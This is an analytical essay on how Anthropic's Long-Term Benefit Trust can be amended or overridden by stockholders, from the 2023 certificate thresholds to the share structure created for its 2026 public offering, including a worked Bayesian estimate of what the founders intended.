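But founders who hoped the Trust would last might still have wanted the override as a check on the trustees. Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, call it a "kill switch" and use the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's to show what can happen without one. When the consumer goods company Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it accepted an independent board that chose its own successors and could overrule Unilever to protect the brand's social mission. For about two decades the board and Unilever settled their conflicts in private.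 Then in July 2021 the board announced that the company wouldn't renew its Israeli licensee's contract. Boycotts, divestment by several US states and lawsuits followed, and the directors' decision cost investors a great deal. In 2022 Unilever gave the licensee what it needed to sell the ice cream permanently in Israel and the territories Israel controls, which was the opposite of what the directors wanted.

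A kill switch reduces this risk mainly by deterrence. Trustees who know that a supermajority of stockholders can remove them will try not to provoke one. If the deterrent works, stockholders never have to use the switch, so drafters can think an override is essential and still expect it to go unused.

Fried and Reiter infer this purpose from the clause's structure and effects. The timing fits, since Anthropic set up its arrangement in June 2023, almost two years after the Ben & Jerry's dispute became public, but they offer no evidence that anyone at Anthropic had that dispute in mind. Fried has been an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes in the paper. Morley and colleagues offer better support for the same reading in their explanation of the override. They wrote that it works against "the actions of the Voting Trustees" and protects stockholders.

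### Whether a stricter rule was available

Delaware's courts enforce supermajority requirements. In *Centaur Partners, IV v. National Intergroup, Inc.* (1990), an investor wanted to enlarge a company's board so that stockholders could elect a majority of it at the next annual meeting. The Delaware Supreme Court held that the company's certificate of incorporation was "clear and unambiguous" in requiring an 80% vote for this.

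In a more recent case before the Delaware Court of Chancery, a company planned to convert into a different legal entity, and its certificate required a supermajority to change certain articles. A stockholder argued that the conversion needed the supermajority because it would replace the whole certificate. The company replied that a conversion is a separate legal act with its own voting rule, and cited 35 years of Delaware decisions. A founder who wants a dependable lock should therefore name conversions and mergers as well as amendments. Such a gap is weak evidence that anyone planned an exit, since a drafter can leave it by accident.

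It is harder to say whether investors would have accepted a stricter rule. By 2023 there were two precedents for guardians whom investors couldn't remove. Unilever had accepted them at Ben & Jerry's, although that was a small part of its business. Investors had put billions of dollars into OpenAI while a nonprofit board controlled it. But OpenAI inherited its structure from its start as a nonprofit, and Fried and Reiter count only Ben & Jerry's and Anthropic as having chosen theirs deliberately. They predict that few companies will choose fully protected guardians again.

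If Anthropic's investors would have refused to invest without an override, the clause is evidence of what investors required in 2023, and only weak evidence of what the founders planned. But founders who can't avoid an override can still bargain over the vote it takes. The threshold could be anywhere from 51% to 95%, and an investor who insists on some way out may not care much whether it takes 75% or 85%. The size of the threshold is therefore probably better evidence of what founders wanted than the existence of the clause.

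### Whose expectations the clause reflects

An investor would want an override that protects stockholders. If the investors did ask for it, the clause shows what worried them, and the founders may have accepted it with regret.

Choi, Scott and Gulati (2020), in *Revising Boilerplate*, discuss the theory that bad contract terms persist because the people who handle the deals are short-sighted. Buccola and Hoffman's *Precedent Terms*, based on interviews about loans to heavily indebted companies, describes some terms that vary from deal to deal and that everyone involved knows are important, although nobody can work out what a small change in them is worth. The two sides settle these terms by arguing about what other borrowers recently got. Lenders complain that borrowers now have too much freedom, and even some borrowers' specialists agree off the record. So a clause can be well understood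 and closely negotiated, and still go further than the people who negotiated it think is reasonable.

Founders do sign these documents, though, and a founder who accepts an override after discussing it has at least foreseen that someone might use it. Who gains from a term can also suggest who proposed it. Investors gain from having an override, but they gain nothing when the vote needed to use it rises over time, as it does at Anthropic. The rise makes their power harder to exercise, so they are unlikely to have proposed it. Morley and colleagues attribute it partly to an "increasing need for commitment" as the company's technology becomes more powerful, which sounds like something the founders wanted. The rise may also have been a compromise, in which investors got a low threshold early on and accepted a higher one later.

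### A worked example

Some rough arithmetic helps to show how much these clues are worth together. All the numbers here are illustrative, since nobody has measured them.

The founders could have had either of two expectations. Under the "expected revision" hypothesis, they thought it more likely than not that someone would change the safeguard. Under the "meant to last, with error correction" hypothesis, they thought it would probably survive but wanted a way to fix a serious mistake. Each hypothesis starts with a 50% probability.

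For each clue, the likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing it under expected revision, divided by the probability of seeing it under meant to last. Bayes' rule then gives

final odds = starting odds × ratio 1 × ratio 2 × ratio 3

and odds of *x* to 1 correspond to a probability of *x* / (1 + *x*).

| Clue | Chance if revision was expected | Chance if meant to last | Likelihood ratio | Probability of expected revision so far |
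|---|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary amendment clause | 99% | 95% | 1.04 | 51% |
| An override without the trustees' consent | 40% | 20% | 2 | 68% |
| A threshold that rises over time, given an override | 10% | 40% | 0.25 | 34% |

The product is 1.04 × 2 × 0.25 = 0.52, and 0.52 / 1.52 is about 34%. The ordinary clause raises the estimated probability that revision was expected by one percentage point. The override raises it much more, but the rising threshold more than cancels that increase, because people who expect to loosen a rule have little reason to make loosening it harder every year.

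Different inputs change the answer considerably:

| Change to the example | Probability of expected revision |
|---|---|
| None | 34% |
| Start at 25% instead of 50% | 15% |
| Start at 75% | 61% |
| Ignore the ordinary amendment clause | 33% |
| Override has a ratio of 1 (investors would have insisted on it either way) | 21% |
| Override has a ratio of 4 | 51% |
| Rising threshold has a ratio of 0.5 | 51% |
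| Ignore the rising threshold | 68% |

A cynic who starts out 75% confident that revision was expected still thinks it probably was after seeing all three clues, but someone who starts at 50% doesn't. The ratio for the rising threshold also depends on the size of the rise, which Anthropic hasn't published. A rise from 55% to 60% would be a token change and might justify a ratio close to 1, whereas a rise from 75% to 90% would be a serious attempt at entrenchment.

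The example also leaves out the possibility that Anthropic's founders had no settled expectation, which is common enough among people starting a company. If there is a one in three chance of this after taking the clues into account, the other two hypotheses share the remaining two-thirds, and the probability that the founders expected revision falls from 34% to about 23%.

### Clues that depend on each other

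The ratios can be multiplied only if each one is calculated given the earlier clues. A threshold for using an override can't rise unless there is an override, so the 10% and 40% in the example are shares of the founders who included an override.

Using shares of all founders instead would count the override twice. Among founders who expect revision, 40% include an override and a tenth of those add a rising threshold, which makes 4% of the total. Among founders who mean their rules to last, 20% include an override and 40% of those add a rising threshold, which makes 8%. These shares already include the chance of having an override, so using them wrongly raises the ratio from 0.25 to 0.5 and gives a final probability of 51%.

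Counting repeated clauses separately is a similar mistake. Anthropic's override appears in the certificate, the trust agreement and the related contracts, which all share the same amendment procedures. A reader who counted each appearance as separate evidence would multiply by 2 three times and arrive at 68%. But the drafters made one decision and applied it three times, so the second and third appearances add almost no evidence.

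Separate clauses can have a common cause too. If one large investor demanded both an override and a say over certain board decisions, both clauses are mostly evidence about that investor. Treating them as two independent signs of the founders' plans would overstate the evidence.

### Better evidence than the clause itself

Negotiating drafts would be the best evidence, because they show who proposed a term and what the other side gave up for it. The case for expected revision would be much stronger if the founders proposed the override themselves and asked for a low threshold, and would mostly disappear if their first draft had no override and the investors' lawyers added one. Companies almost never publish their drafts, so outsiders usually see them only if a lawsuit makes them public.

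Statements from the time come next, and private ones are better than public ones. An email from a founder to a lawyer the week before signing is better evidence than a company announcement, but even a public statement is useful if it is early enough. Adams (2014), in *Dysfunction in Contract Drafting*, points out that no evidence from the time shows the original purpose of the pari passu clause, so there was plenty of room for stories about it.

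Anthropic's record is better. Morley and colleagues published their account of the Trust in October 2023, about four months after the company set it up. They wrote that Anthropic saw the Trust as "a kind of modest experiment", and people who run experiments usually expect to adjust them. But they also wrote that any flexibility had to be consistent with "the need for commitment and durability", which suggests the opposite. Both remarks come from the company's own lawyers, who had reason to reassure both investors and the public, so neither is strong evidence.

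The investors' terms are weaker evidence, because they mainly show what investors wanted. Anthropic's investors' rights agreement is also unpublished, and Fried and Reiter note that it could in theory leave the directors elected by the Trust with little power except to block decisions. Share prices probably don't help much either. If Buccola and Hoffman are right, investors can care about a term without being able to price it, so a high valuation doesn't show that they thought the Trust was harmless.

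Drafters' later recollections are among the weakest evidence of what they expected, since the senior bond lawyers were experienced and apparently sincere but still got the history wrong. Later use of a clause is also weak evidence.

### Reading intent from later use

The use someone makes of a clause doesn't by itself show that the drafters put it there for that purpose. Elliott won in Brussels using the pari passu clause, though governments and their advisers were certain that Elliott's reading of it was wrong. Likewise, Fried and Reiter write that nobody in 2000 would have imagined Ben & Jerry's directors fighting Unilever over the Israeli-Palestinian conflict. The people who used the power in 2021 hadn't negotiated it, and they were responding to events that the negotiators couldn't have known about.

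Hindsight makes the outcome look more predictable than it was, which inflates the likelihood ratio. Suppose stockholders have a 60% chance of using an override within ten years if the founders expected revision, and a 40% chance if the founders meant the safeguard to last. The second figure is high because ten years is a long time for an AI company, and much could go wrong that the founders didn't foresee. If stockholders do use the override, the likelihood ratio is 1.5, which raises the 34% in the worked example to 44%. A reader who thinks use was ten times more likely if the founders expected revision would reach 84%.

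The same caution applies to a clause that nobody has used. With these figures, ten years without use would lower the estimate only from 34% to 26%. Stockholders may have left the clause unused because they never disliked anything the trustees did, or because they couldn't gather enough votes.

Later use of a clause is better evidence of what its drafters expected when they use it themselves, soon after writing it, and for a reason they had already discussed. If founders sign a safeguard in June and remove it in September, their circumstances have had little time to change. xAI gave up its benefit corporation status about a year after its founding. That is more suggestive than the same decision after fifteen years, though a new AI company's plans can change within a year.

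## Stockholder power to change Anthropic's trust, 2023 to 2025

Anthropic's founders revised their main safeguard before it had exercised any power. In 2021 they wrote a "Long-Term Benefit Committee" into the documents for the company's Series A, an early sale of shares to investors. The committee wasn't due to elect a director until 2023. In the meantime, Anthropic looked for weaknesses in the legal structure and searched for suitable members, and the committee became the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

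### How the Trust got its seats

When Anthropic closed its Series C funding round in 2023, it amended its certificate of incorporation to create the Trust's Class T stock. The stock initially carried the right to elect one of five directors. That number would rise to two and then three as time passed or the company raised enough money, and Anthropic promised that the Trust would elect a majority within four years regardless. Series C and later investors also gained the right to elect a director to a new board seat.

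Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees, among them the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano and Jason Matheny, who ran the RAND Corporation, a research institute. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their successors, but according to Morley and colleagues, they must first consult the company's directors and chief executive. Trustees can ask the company for information, which it may withhold to protect customers' confidential data or when the effort of providing it would far exceed the benefit.

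Anthropic gave two reasons for handing over the seats gradually. Doing so would let it "course-correct an experimental structure". It also supposed that a young company works best when it consults few people, and needs more checks as its effects on society grow.

Zach Stein-Perlman, who writes the blog AI Lab Watch, obtained the certificate from Delaware and described it in *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* (2024). By his account, the Trust could elect two of the five directors from July 2024 and three from November 2024, more than two years ahead of the deadline. The Trust had planned to elect its first director in September 2023, but Anthropic did not announce the choice, Jay Kreps, until May 2024. By then Christiano and Matheny had both left the Trust, and at the end of that month nobody had replaced them.

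The Trust can lose its board majority when one of its seats is empty. In October 2026 the board had seven seats, and the Trust had filled three of its four. The other three directors answered to other stockholders. According to loops, the chief executive breaks ties as long as he is a director and has no conflict of interest, so Dario Amodei could decide tied votes until the trustees filled the last seat.

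### Three ways to change the Trust

Anthropic's outside lawyers describe one set of amendment procedures for any change that could materially alter the Trust or its rights. There are three routes:

1. The trustees and the stockholders agree.
2. The trustees and the directors agree, but only until the trustees gain the power to elect a majority of the board.
3. A supermajority of the stockholders decides without the trustees.

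The time limit on the second route protects stockholders. Once the trustees elect most of the directors, they could in effect be negotiating with their own appointees, and the two groups might extend the trustees' powers without consulting the stockholders. From November 2024, then, every route required the stockholders' agreement.

The third route is the override. In its announcement, Anthropic was more open than its lawyers were about the difficulty of designing it. The company wanted a structure "resilient to end runs while the stakes are high", but thought it "rare to get something like this right on the first try". It expected the trustees to agree to most adjustments, and included the override because the whole structure was experimental.

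Anthropic justified the rising threshold by arguing that experience would reduce the need to adjust the design. That makes sense for design errors, since a badly worded information right or an unworkable appointment process should show up in the first few years. It is less convincing for the trustees, who elect their own successors indefinitely. Trustees elected in 2035 could be reckless or incompetent, and ten years of experience with their predecessors wouldn't be much help. So a rising threshold suits an override meant mainly to repair the structure better than one meant mainly to restrain trustees, although Morley and colleagues describe the clause as a defense against the trustees' actions.

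Neither Anthropic nor its lawyers said how large the supermajorities were.

### The argument that the Trust may be powerless

Stein-Perlman (2024) mainly criticized that omission in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*. He pointed out that a "supermajority" could mean almost anything, and that a few large investors, perhaps Amazon and Google, might hold enough shares to reach it easily. If so, the Trust could act only as long as stockholders tolerated it. They wouldn't have to vote, because the threat of a vote would deter the trustees, an effect Fried and Reiter later praised as protecting investors. Whether that effect is a protection or a defect depends on how often the trustees are likely to be right when they disagree with the stockholders.

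Stein-Perlman also argued that Anthropic could easily publish the percentage, so its silence suggested that the percentage was embarrassing. This inference is reasonable but not strong, because private companies habitually keep most agreements with their investors confidential, whether the terms are good or bad, and the figures turned out to be in a Delaware filing that anybody could order. Stein-Perlman didn't argue that the Trust should have as much power as possible, and he allowed that somebody else might need a way to intervene if it collapsed or did something illegitimate.

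Some replies were more pessimistic than the post. Ozzie Gooen wrote that few boards and governance structures are very effective, so people should expect this one to be mediocre until they see a lot of evidence otherwise. He added that a company shouldn't get the benefit of the doubt just because such evidence is hard to produce. Commenters on the version titled *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* doubted that the formal rules mattered much. One thought that Anthropic's employees and leaders had far more practical power than its board, whoever elected it.

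Another commenter argued that Amazon and Google must have some way to prevent Anthropic from pausing its work for months or years, since they would hardly put billions of dollars into a company that might do so. Someone replied that investors often accept a risk of losing everything if they think it is small, and that these two may have judged a long pause unlikely. That reply is correct but incomplete, and the terms of the two companies' shares, described below, also support it.

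Commenters also disagreed over the word "powerless". One pointed out that a US president's veto still matters even though Congress can override it. Another replied that a president whose opponents hold a disciplined supermajority in Congress effectively has no veto. On that view, whether the trust is powerless depends on who holds the votes and whether they act together, as well as on the size of the required vote.

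### What the certificate requires

Stein-Perlman ordered the certificate soon afterwards and published its voting rules. To change the provisions on the Trust, the company needs a stockholder vote that meets the certificate's "Transfer Approval Threshold". Stockholders can meet it either through separate votes by the founders, the Series A holders and the other holders of voting preferred stock (the kind of share that venture investors usually buy), or through a single vote of all the voting stock. The figures for these votes changed in November 2025, a year after the Trust gained the right to elect a majority of the board.

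| Who votes | Until November 2025 | From November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| **Separate votes (all three needed)** | | |
| Voting common stock held by founders | More than 50% | At least 75% |
| Series A preferred stock | More than 50% | At least 50% |
| Other voting preferred stock | More than 50% | At least 75% |
| **Or a single vote** | | |
| All voting stock except Class T | At least 75% | At least 85% |
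| **And in either case** | | |
| Board of directors | At least 75% | At least 75% |

The Series A requirement fell slightly, from a majority to exactly half. There is no obvious reason for the change, and it may just be a mistake.

Anthropic had announced that the required supermajorities would increase "as the Trust's power phases in". The certificate's figures stayed the same while the Trust went from one seat to two and then three, and rose once, a year later. Stein-Perlman called the announcement "odd and misleading" if it referred to these figures, though he allowed that it might refer to the trust agreement instead. The delay suits an experiment, because it gave stockholders a year to watch the Trust with its full powers before changing it became harder. It also meant that the Trust was easiest to change during its first year with the right to elect a majority, when a nervous investor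 would have had most reason to try.

### Counting the votes

Anthropic has seven co-founders. If they hold equal amounts of stock, four of them have a majority of the founders' shares (57%). Five have only 71%, so meeting the later 75% requirement takes six. On that assumption, blocking the separate votes took four founders before November 2025 and has taken two since.

Before November 2025, a bloc with more than 25% of the votes could stop a change in the single vote. Now a bloc with more than 15% can. An investor with 16% of all the votes can therefore block a change in the single vote, but the change can still pass if the separate votes approve it.

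To see how the two routes interact, suppose a company has 1,000 votes. Its seven founders have 40 each (280 in total), Series A holders have 100, other preferred holders have 420, and employees and other common stockholders have 200.

| Fewest votes needed | Until November 2025 | From November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Separate votes | 160 + 51 + 211 = 422 | 240 + 50 + 315 = 605 |
| Single vote | 750 | 850 |

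Under the earlier rule, certain stockholders with about 42% of the votes could have approved a change to the Trust. The employees' 200 votes wouldn't have counted. The "supermajority" in the public descriptions could therefore have been a minority, and the 2025 increase was larger than the move from 75% to 85% suggests.

Both routes depend heavily on the founders. In this example, the other stockholders have 720 votes in total. They needed one founder's support to win the single vote before November 2025, and they have needed four since. The separate votes can't succeed without most of the founders' stock. The override therefore looks less like a pure concession to investors and more like a power for founders and investors to use together. If the founders' share of the votes fell below 15%, though, the other stockholders could reach 85% without any of them.

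A change also needs the approval of 75% of the board. With five directors, that means four votes, since three is only 60%, so two directors can block a change. Two can also block one on a seven-seat board, where the rule requires six votes because five is about 71%. Stein-Perlman expected the rule to give the Trust "tons of independence" once it elected three directors, but two are enough to block a change, and the Trust had the right to elect two from July 2024.

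A company might try to get round this by adding directors. On a board of twelve, three directors chosen by the Trust would hold a quarter of the seats, so the other nine could reach 75% without them. Stein-Perlman first thought Anthropic could weaken the Trust by amending the rules on who elects the board, but concluded that another provision prevents this. A director chosen by the Trust might also sincerely decide that the Trust needs changing, though the trustees can remove such a director if they notice in time.

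### Stein-Perlman's update, and the Amazon and Google worry

Stein-Perlman changed his mind only a little after reading the certificate. He wrote that his concerns "all still stand in some form" and that finding nothing bad was a small positive sign. He thought the threshold was low until November 2025, but couldn't judge it after that without knowing who held which shares. He also warned that he lacked the background to spot a well-hidden loophole. Later, after trying to work out the shareholdings, he said he tentatively found the threshold very reasonable, but he still wanted to see the trust agreement.

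His worry about Amazon and Google has less support. The threshold excludes non-voting preferred stock, so those shares count neither for nor against a change. The certificate doesn't name the holders, but Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed for its public offering, describes the owners of its current non-voting stock as "primarily strategic business partners". Amazon and Google, which invest in Anthropic and sell it computing power, fit that description. If their earlier shares had no votes either, they couldn't have helped to reach 75% or 85%, however much they had invested. They would also have invested without the veto over the Trust that the commenter on Stein-Perlman's post supposed they needed.

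Excluding Amazon's and Google's shares makes everybody else's votes count for more. If the made-up company had another 250 shares without votes, 850 votes would still be 85% of the vote but only 68% of the shares. The remaining investors also want a return on their money, so excluding Amazon and Google addresses the worry about those two companies but not the more general worry about investors.

Large partners can also have influence without votes. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, reports that Google can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets, and that Amazon has capped its stake at 12%. A trustee considering a long pause in development would have to think about that $30 billion whatever the certificate provides. But any company that needs money faces this kind of pressure, and Anthropic would face it even if nobody could amend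 the Trust.

### Where is the override?

The certificate also requires three-quarters of the board to approve an override, which the lawyers' description omits. Once the Trust had elected two directors willing to vote no, stockholders couldn't amend the certificate to remove the Trust's rights.

Stein-Perlman noted a second obstacle in a footnote. As he read the certificate, Class T stock lasts until the Trust decides to convert it, and Anthropic can't take away the holder's powers while the stock exists. That would make the 75% and 85% thresholds rather pointless as a way to override the Trust. He said this reading "seems crazy", suspected he had misunderstood the provision, and set the issue aside.

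More than two years later, loops read an amended version of the certificate and reached much the same conclusion, finding no stockholder override. Class T could become ordinary common stock only with the Trust's consent and a supermajority of several other classes. That two people independently reached this reading is some evidence for it, although neither was offering a legal opinion and they read different versions of the text.

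If they are right, the override has to be in the trust agreement. All of these accounts would be roughly true if a large enough majority of stockholders could change that agreement to replace the trustees or require them to agree to a conversion. The Trust would then give the consent the certificate requires. The stockholders would not need to amend the certificate, so the directors might have no vote on the change. This is a guess about how the documents fit together, but it shows why even a strong-looking protection in the certificate isn't enough to determine how secure the Trust was.

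Outsiders couldn't check the Trust's terms from 2023 to 2025. As late as October 22, 2026, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, described them as undisclosed. Four days later, according to Rijo, Anthropic filed the trust and founder agreements with its registration statement. By then the company was replacing its share structure. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) interprets the new structure as letting the founders and employees together overrule the Trust. Because the agreements were filed during that change, they may not show what the founders signed in 2023.

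The Voting Agreement mentioned in the certificate could matter just as much. loops infers that the Trust is a party to it. The agreement might only record who elects which director, or it might also commit the Trust to voting for certain people. The trustees could then keep every right in the certificate but have little choice about how to use the most important one, the right to elect directors.

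### What it means to "enforce" the Trust

Stein-Perlman was also suspicious of the right of the company and its larger long-term stockholders to enforce the Trust, a power that sounds like an override. He first thought this looked like a simple way for them to subvert the Trust. After reading the certificate, he still expected most of the stockholders' power over the Trust to come from the trust agreement, particularly this clause.

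Enforcing a trust usually means asking a court to make the trustees follow its terms. If a trustee secretly took a payment from a rival AI company, or the trustees refused to elect any directors, somebody would need the right to sue. An enforcer can hold the trustees to the existing rules but can't write new ones. Stein-Perlman later said that someone independent had told him the provision was normal in Delaware and mattered only if the Trust broke its rules. He was relieved, though he hadn't verified the claim.

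The rules leave room for argument because they require trustees to balance stockholders' financial interests with the mission. If the trustees elected directors who then delayed a profitable model for a year, stockholders could claim that the trustees had ignored those interests. The stockholders would probably lose if the trustees had considered the financial effects carefully and kept a record. But a lawsuit is expensive and unpleasant even for the winner, and trustees on one-year terms may not want to spend a term giving depositions. The holding requirement at least prevents investors from buying shares in order to sue right away.

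The clause may be least useful when the Trust does too little. Stockholders have little reason to sue over a board seat the Trust leaves empty, since the vacancy gives the directors they chose a larger share of the votes. Enforcement therefore constrains trustees who do too much, but it is a much weaker power than the override, which could change the rules an enforcer relies on.

### Which of the four claims the record supports

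The documents provided for revision, though it is unclear which document stockholders would have had to use. Anthropic and its lawyers also foresaw revision. Both discussed it in public within months of creating the Trust and explained why they had made one kind of change easier than another.

Anthropic's statement supports the view that the company expected adjustments, though not necessarily every kind of revision. It describes how "most adjustments" will happen, which assumes there will be some, and it predicts "less need for iteration" later, which implies some need at the start. The founders had also already turned a committee into a trust, which supports the same view. Anthropic later enlarged the board from five seats to seven, and the Trust's share rose from three to four, which preserved its majority.

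There is much less evidence that Anthropic expected stockholders to override the trustees. It expected the trustees to agree to most changes and described an override by stockholders as a failsafe, which suggests it hoped not to need one. These were public statements, so they should be given less weight. But the certificate, which Anthropic wrote for legal effect and not for publicity, is consistent with them. It made changes harder after a trial year and gave the Trust's own directors the votes to block an amendment.

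The published figures also allow a better guess in the earlier worked example, which gave a rising threshold a likelihood ratio of 0.25. A single step from 75% to 85% is a modest increase, so 0.4 might be fairer. The product becomes 1.04 × 2 × 0.4 = 0.83, and the probability that the founders expected someone to change the safeguard rises from 34% to 45%. Someone who gives more weight to the separate votes, where the increase was probably larger, would choose a lower ratio and get a probability between 34% and 45%. The inputs are too imprecise for that difference to mean much.

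The founders intended one change from the beginning, the phase-in, which gave the Trust more power. Nothing in the 2023 statements or the published thresholds shows a plan to take that power away. A founder with such a plan could have left the threshold at 75%, or kept the Trust at one seat until the four-year deadline. Private emails or early drafts could still show otherwise. On the public record, the founders expected to adjust the Trust with its trustees' agreement, and foresaw that stockholders might one day change it without that agreement.

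## How Anthropic rewrote its share structure for its 2026 public offering

Anthropic wrote its 2023 rules for changing the Trust with a private company in mind. Two of the three separate votes belonged to holders of preferred stock, which usually turns into common stock when a company goes public. After an initial public offering (IPO), nobody would have been left to cast those votes, so Anthropic needed new rules of some kind before listing its shares. The structure it adopted in 2026 also gave the co-founders control of ordinary stockholder votes and employees a limited vote of their own.

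### September to November 2026

Anthropic first made a small change, combining every 1,000 shares of Class T stock into one on September 17, according to *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). The Trust had owned all 1,000 shares, so its power stayed the same. loops read the amended certificate and found that the Trust still elected four directors, common stockholders elected two (Dario and Daniela Amodei), and holders of voting preferred stock elected one (Yasmin Razavi). The certificate also required Anthropic to notify the Trust before certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model. loops expected a second, more interesting amendment just before the offering closed.

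A week later, The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* reported that the company was asking its stockholders to approve founder control. Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026), a Reuters summary of that report, described board elections as a significant exception, but the exception turned out to cover only the Trust's seats.

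Anthropic filed its prospectus publicly on October 26. On November 2 it filed an amended version with newer financial results (Tsai, 2026, *Anthropic S-1*). The offering had gone ahead by November 27, when the company's chief financial officer sold Class A shares for about $90 each (Rao, 2026, *SEC Form 4*). Anthropic had said in the prospectus that it would issue the founders' Class F share immediately before the offering closed and authorize the employees' Class E stock at closing, so both classes should now exist.

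| Class | Who holds it | Voting power | When it ends or converts |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, co-founders and other investors | One vote per share, but never more than 49.9% in total while Class F exists | Doesn't convert |
| N | Mainly strategic business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires it | Generally becomes Class A on a sale to an unaffiliated buyer |
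| F | The co-founders' company (one share) | 50.1% on matters that go to stockholders generally | After fewer than three co-founders have remained for 90 days |
| T | The Trust (one share) | Elects and removes a majority of the directors | No expiry date |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | The holder loses it on joining a rival |

Only Classes A and N carry economic rights.

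### Class F

Founder LLC, whose initial members are seven co-founders, holds the Class F share. The share carries 50.1% of the vote when stockholders elect the three directors the Trust doesn't choose, and on most other stockholder decisions. Anthropic can't dilute that percentage by issuing more stock. If it sold another billion Class A shares, the new owners would split the same 49.9% with the existing ones.

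The founders decide by majority how to vote the share, so any four of the seven can carry an ordinary stockholder vote. If they can't reach a majority, the LLC generally has to split its votes in the same proportions as the Class A holders, which leaves the decision to those holders. Suppose 60% of the Class A votes favor a proposal. If four founders oppose it, it gets 60% of 49.9%, or about 30% of the total, and fails. If the founders are deadlocked, the LLC also casts 60% of its votes in favor, and the proposal passes.

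The founders hold a much smaller share of the company's value than of its votes. Lichtenberg reports that each of the seven owns about 240 million Class A shares, or about 1.7 billion in all. He also reports that 846.8 million Class N shares are about 5% of the company, which implies roughly 17 billion shares in total, so the founders together own about a tenth of Anthropic. Each has pledged to give away 80% of their stock, and could give away 98% without losing a say over Class F. At $90 a share, each founder's remaining 2% would be worth about $430 million.

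Founders lose their membership in the LLC if they leave Anthropic, die or sell too many shares, and can also lose it for "cause", according to Ya Libnan's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026), a copy of a Reuters article. Class F would end only after five of the seven founders had left the LLC. Until then, departures would concentrate Class F's power in fewer people, because with three founders left, two of them could direct 50.1% of the votes.

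It is less clear how firm this end date is. Ya Libnan describes the trigger as two or fewer co-founders "or their successors" remaining. If founders can name successors who count toward the minimum of three, they could keep Class F in place indefinitely, even after they had all retired. Lichtenberg mentions only the founders themselves, in which case founder control would end within a working lifetime.

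Who counts as a founder here depends on the definition. The LLC leaves out Ben Mann, as Dina (2026) pointed out in *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic*. Anthropic responded that "it's still fair to refer to him as a cofounder", which would make eight.

### Class T and Class E

The Trust kept its four of the seven board seats. It can stop company decisions only through the directors it elects, though Bilanz described it before the filing as able to stop them. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the prospectus explicitly denies the trustees any authority over daily management or strategy. They can choose directors and give advice.

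Preferred stockholders used to fill one of the other three seats on their own, and common stockholders filled two. Class F and Class A holders now vote together on all three, so the founders decide who fills them unless the founders are deadlocked. Outside investors lost the only seat they had controlled, and the Trust and the founders now choose the whole board.

Anthropic gives Class E stock to employees, who can vote it on what Popular AI calls "specified protections". Business Standard had earlier described it as a tie-breaker on some corporate issues. Rijo found in the exhibits that employees lose the stock if they go to work for a competitor. If Anthropic abandoned its mission, employees who left for another lab in protest would therefore lose their vote on the protections for that mission, while those who stayed and approved of the change would keep theirs.

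### Who can change the Trust now

The vote now needed to amend or end the Trust is unconfirmed. Anthropic gives no figure on the cover of the prospectus, and Reuters gave none in its reports on the filing. The figure is probably in the prospectus sections on governance and capital stock, or in the trust agreement, which Anthropic filed as an exhibit. The 2023 thresholds may no longer apply, because some of the share classes that voted under them no longer exist.

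The founders can now supply the whole stockholder majority for an ordinary amendment, but Delaware's default rules still require the board to propose it and give Class T a separate vote on losing its power to elect directors. The founders therefore can't remove the Trust by amending the certificate, and the Trust can't amend the certificate without the founders unless they are deadlocked.

Mowshowitz nevertheless concluded from the prospectus that the founders "with the employees" can overrule the Trust. If he is right, the power must come from somewhere other than an ordinary amendment. It could be in the trust agreement, where loops presumed the earlier override was. The new certificate could also provide that Class T loses its powers if particular classes vote to remove them, and such a vote wouldn't require an amendment.

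Class E makes his reading more plausible. Suppose Anthropic had kept its old alternative of a single 85% vote and counted Class F toward it. The founders would start with 50.1% and need another 34.9 percentage points, or about 70% of all the Class A votes. Employees probably couldn't supply that many with their own Class A shares, so the founders would need many votes from outside investors. An override by founders and employees makes more sense if Class E has its own vote on the Trust. A class of stock that has no economic rights and that employees can vote only on certain protections would suit that purpose well.

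Class E might also protect the employees' own rights, or stop the founders from extending Class F. Mowshowitz is probably right about which groups matter, because he based his conclusion on a close reading of the prospectus, but he doesn't establish how large a vote those groups need or what that vote would let them do. Overruling the Trust could mean replacing one reckless trustee or abolishing it.

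In 2023, Morley and colleagues presented the override as a protection for stockholders. If Mowshowitz's reading is right, its function has changed, because founders and employees can use it without outside investors, and public investors can neither use it nor block it. That removes the worry that profit-seeking investors would neutralize the Trust, but employees depend on the founders for their jobs and promotions, so their agreement may not be much of a check.

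### Planning for the end of Class T

Anthropic also planned for a future without the Trust. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, another Reuters article, quotes the company as saying it included these provisions to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change". Even if Class T passed to someone with no commitment to the mission, the directors would have to follow "provisions relating to our public benefit purpose".

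This fallback is much weaker than the Trust, because it leaves little more than the balancing duty that directors of any Delaware public benefit corporation already have. Without the Trust, whoever elected the board could pick directors who interpreted that duty loosely, and by default a simple majority could reword the public benefit.

Under a separate provision, once Class F is gone, the board will divide into three groups of similar size, each serving a three-year term, with one group up for election each year. On a seven-seat board the groups would have two or three members, so a hostile investor would need at least two annual elections to replace a majority. Companies once used this arrangement widely to resist takeovers, though most large US companies have since moved to annual elections. At Anthropic it would matter most if Class T had also ended, because no investor can take over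 the board by winning stockholder votes while the Trust elects four of the seven directors.

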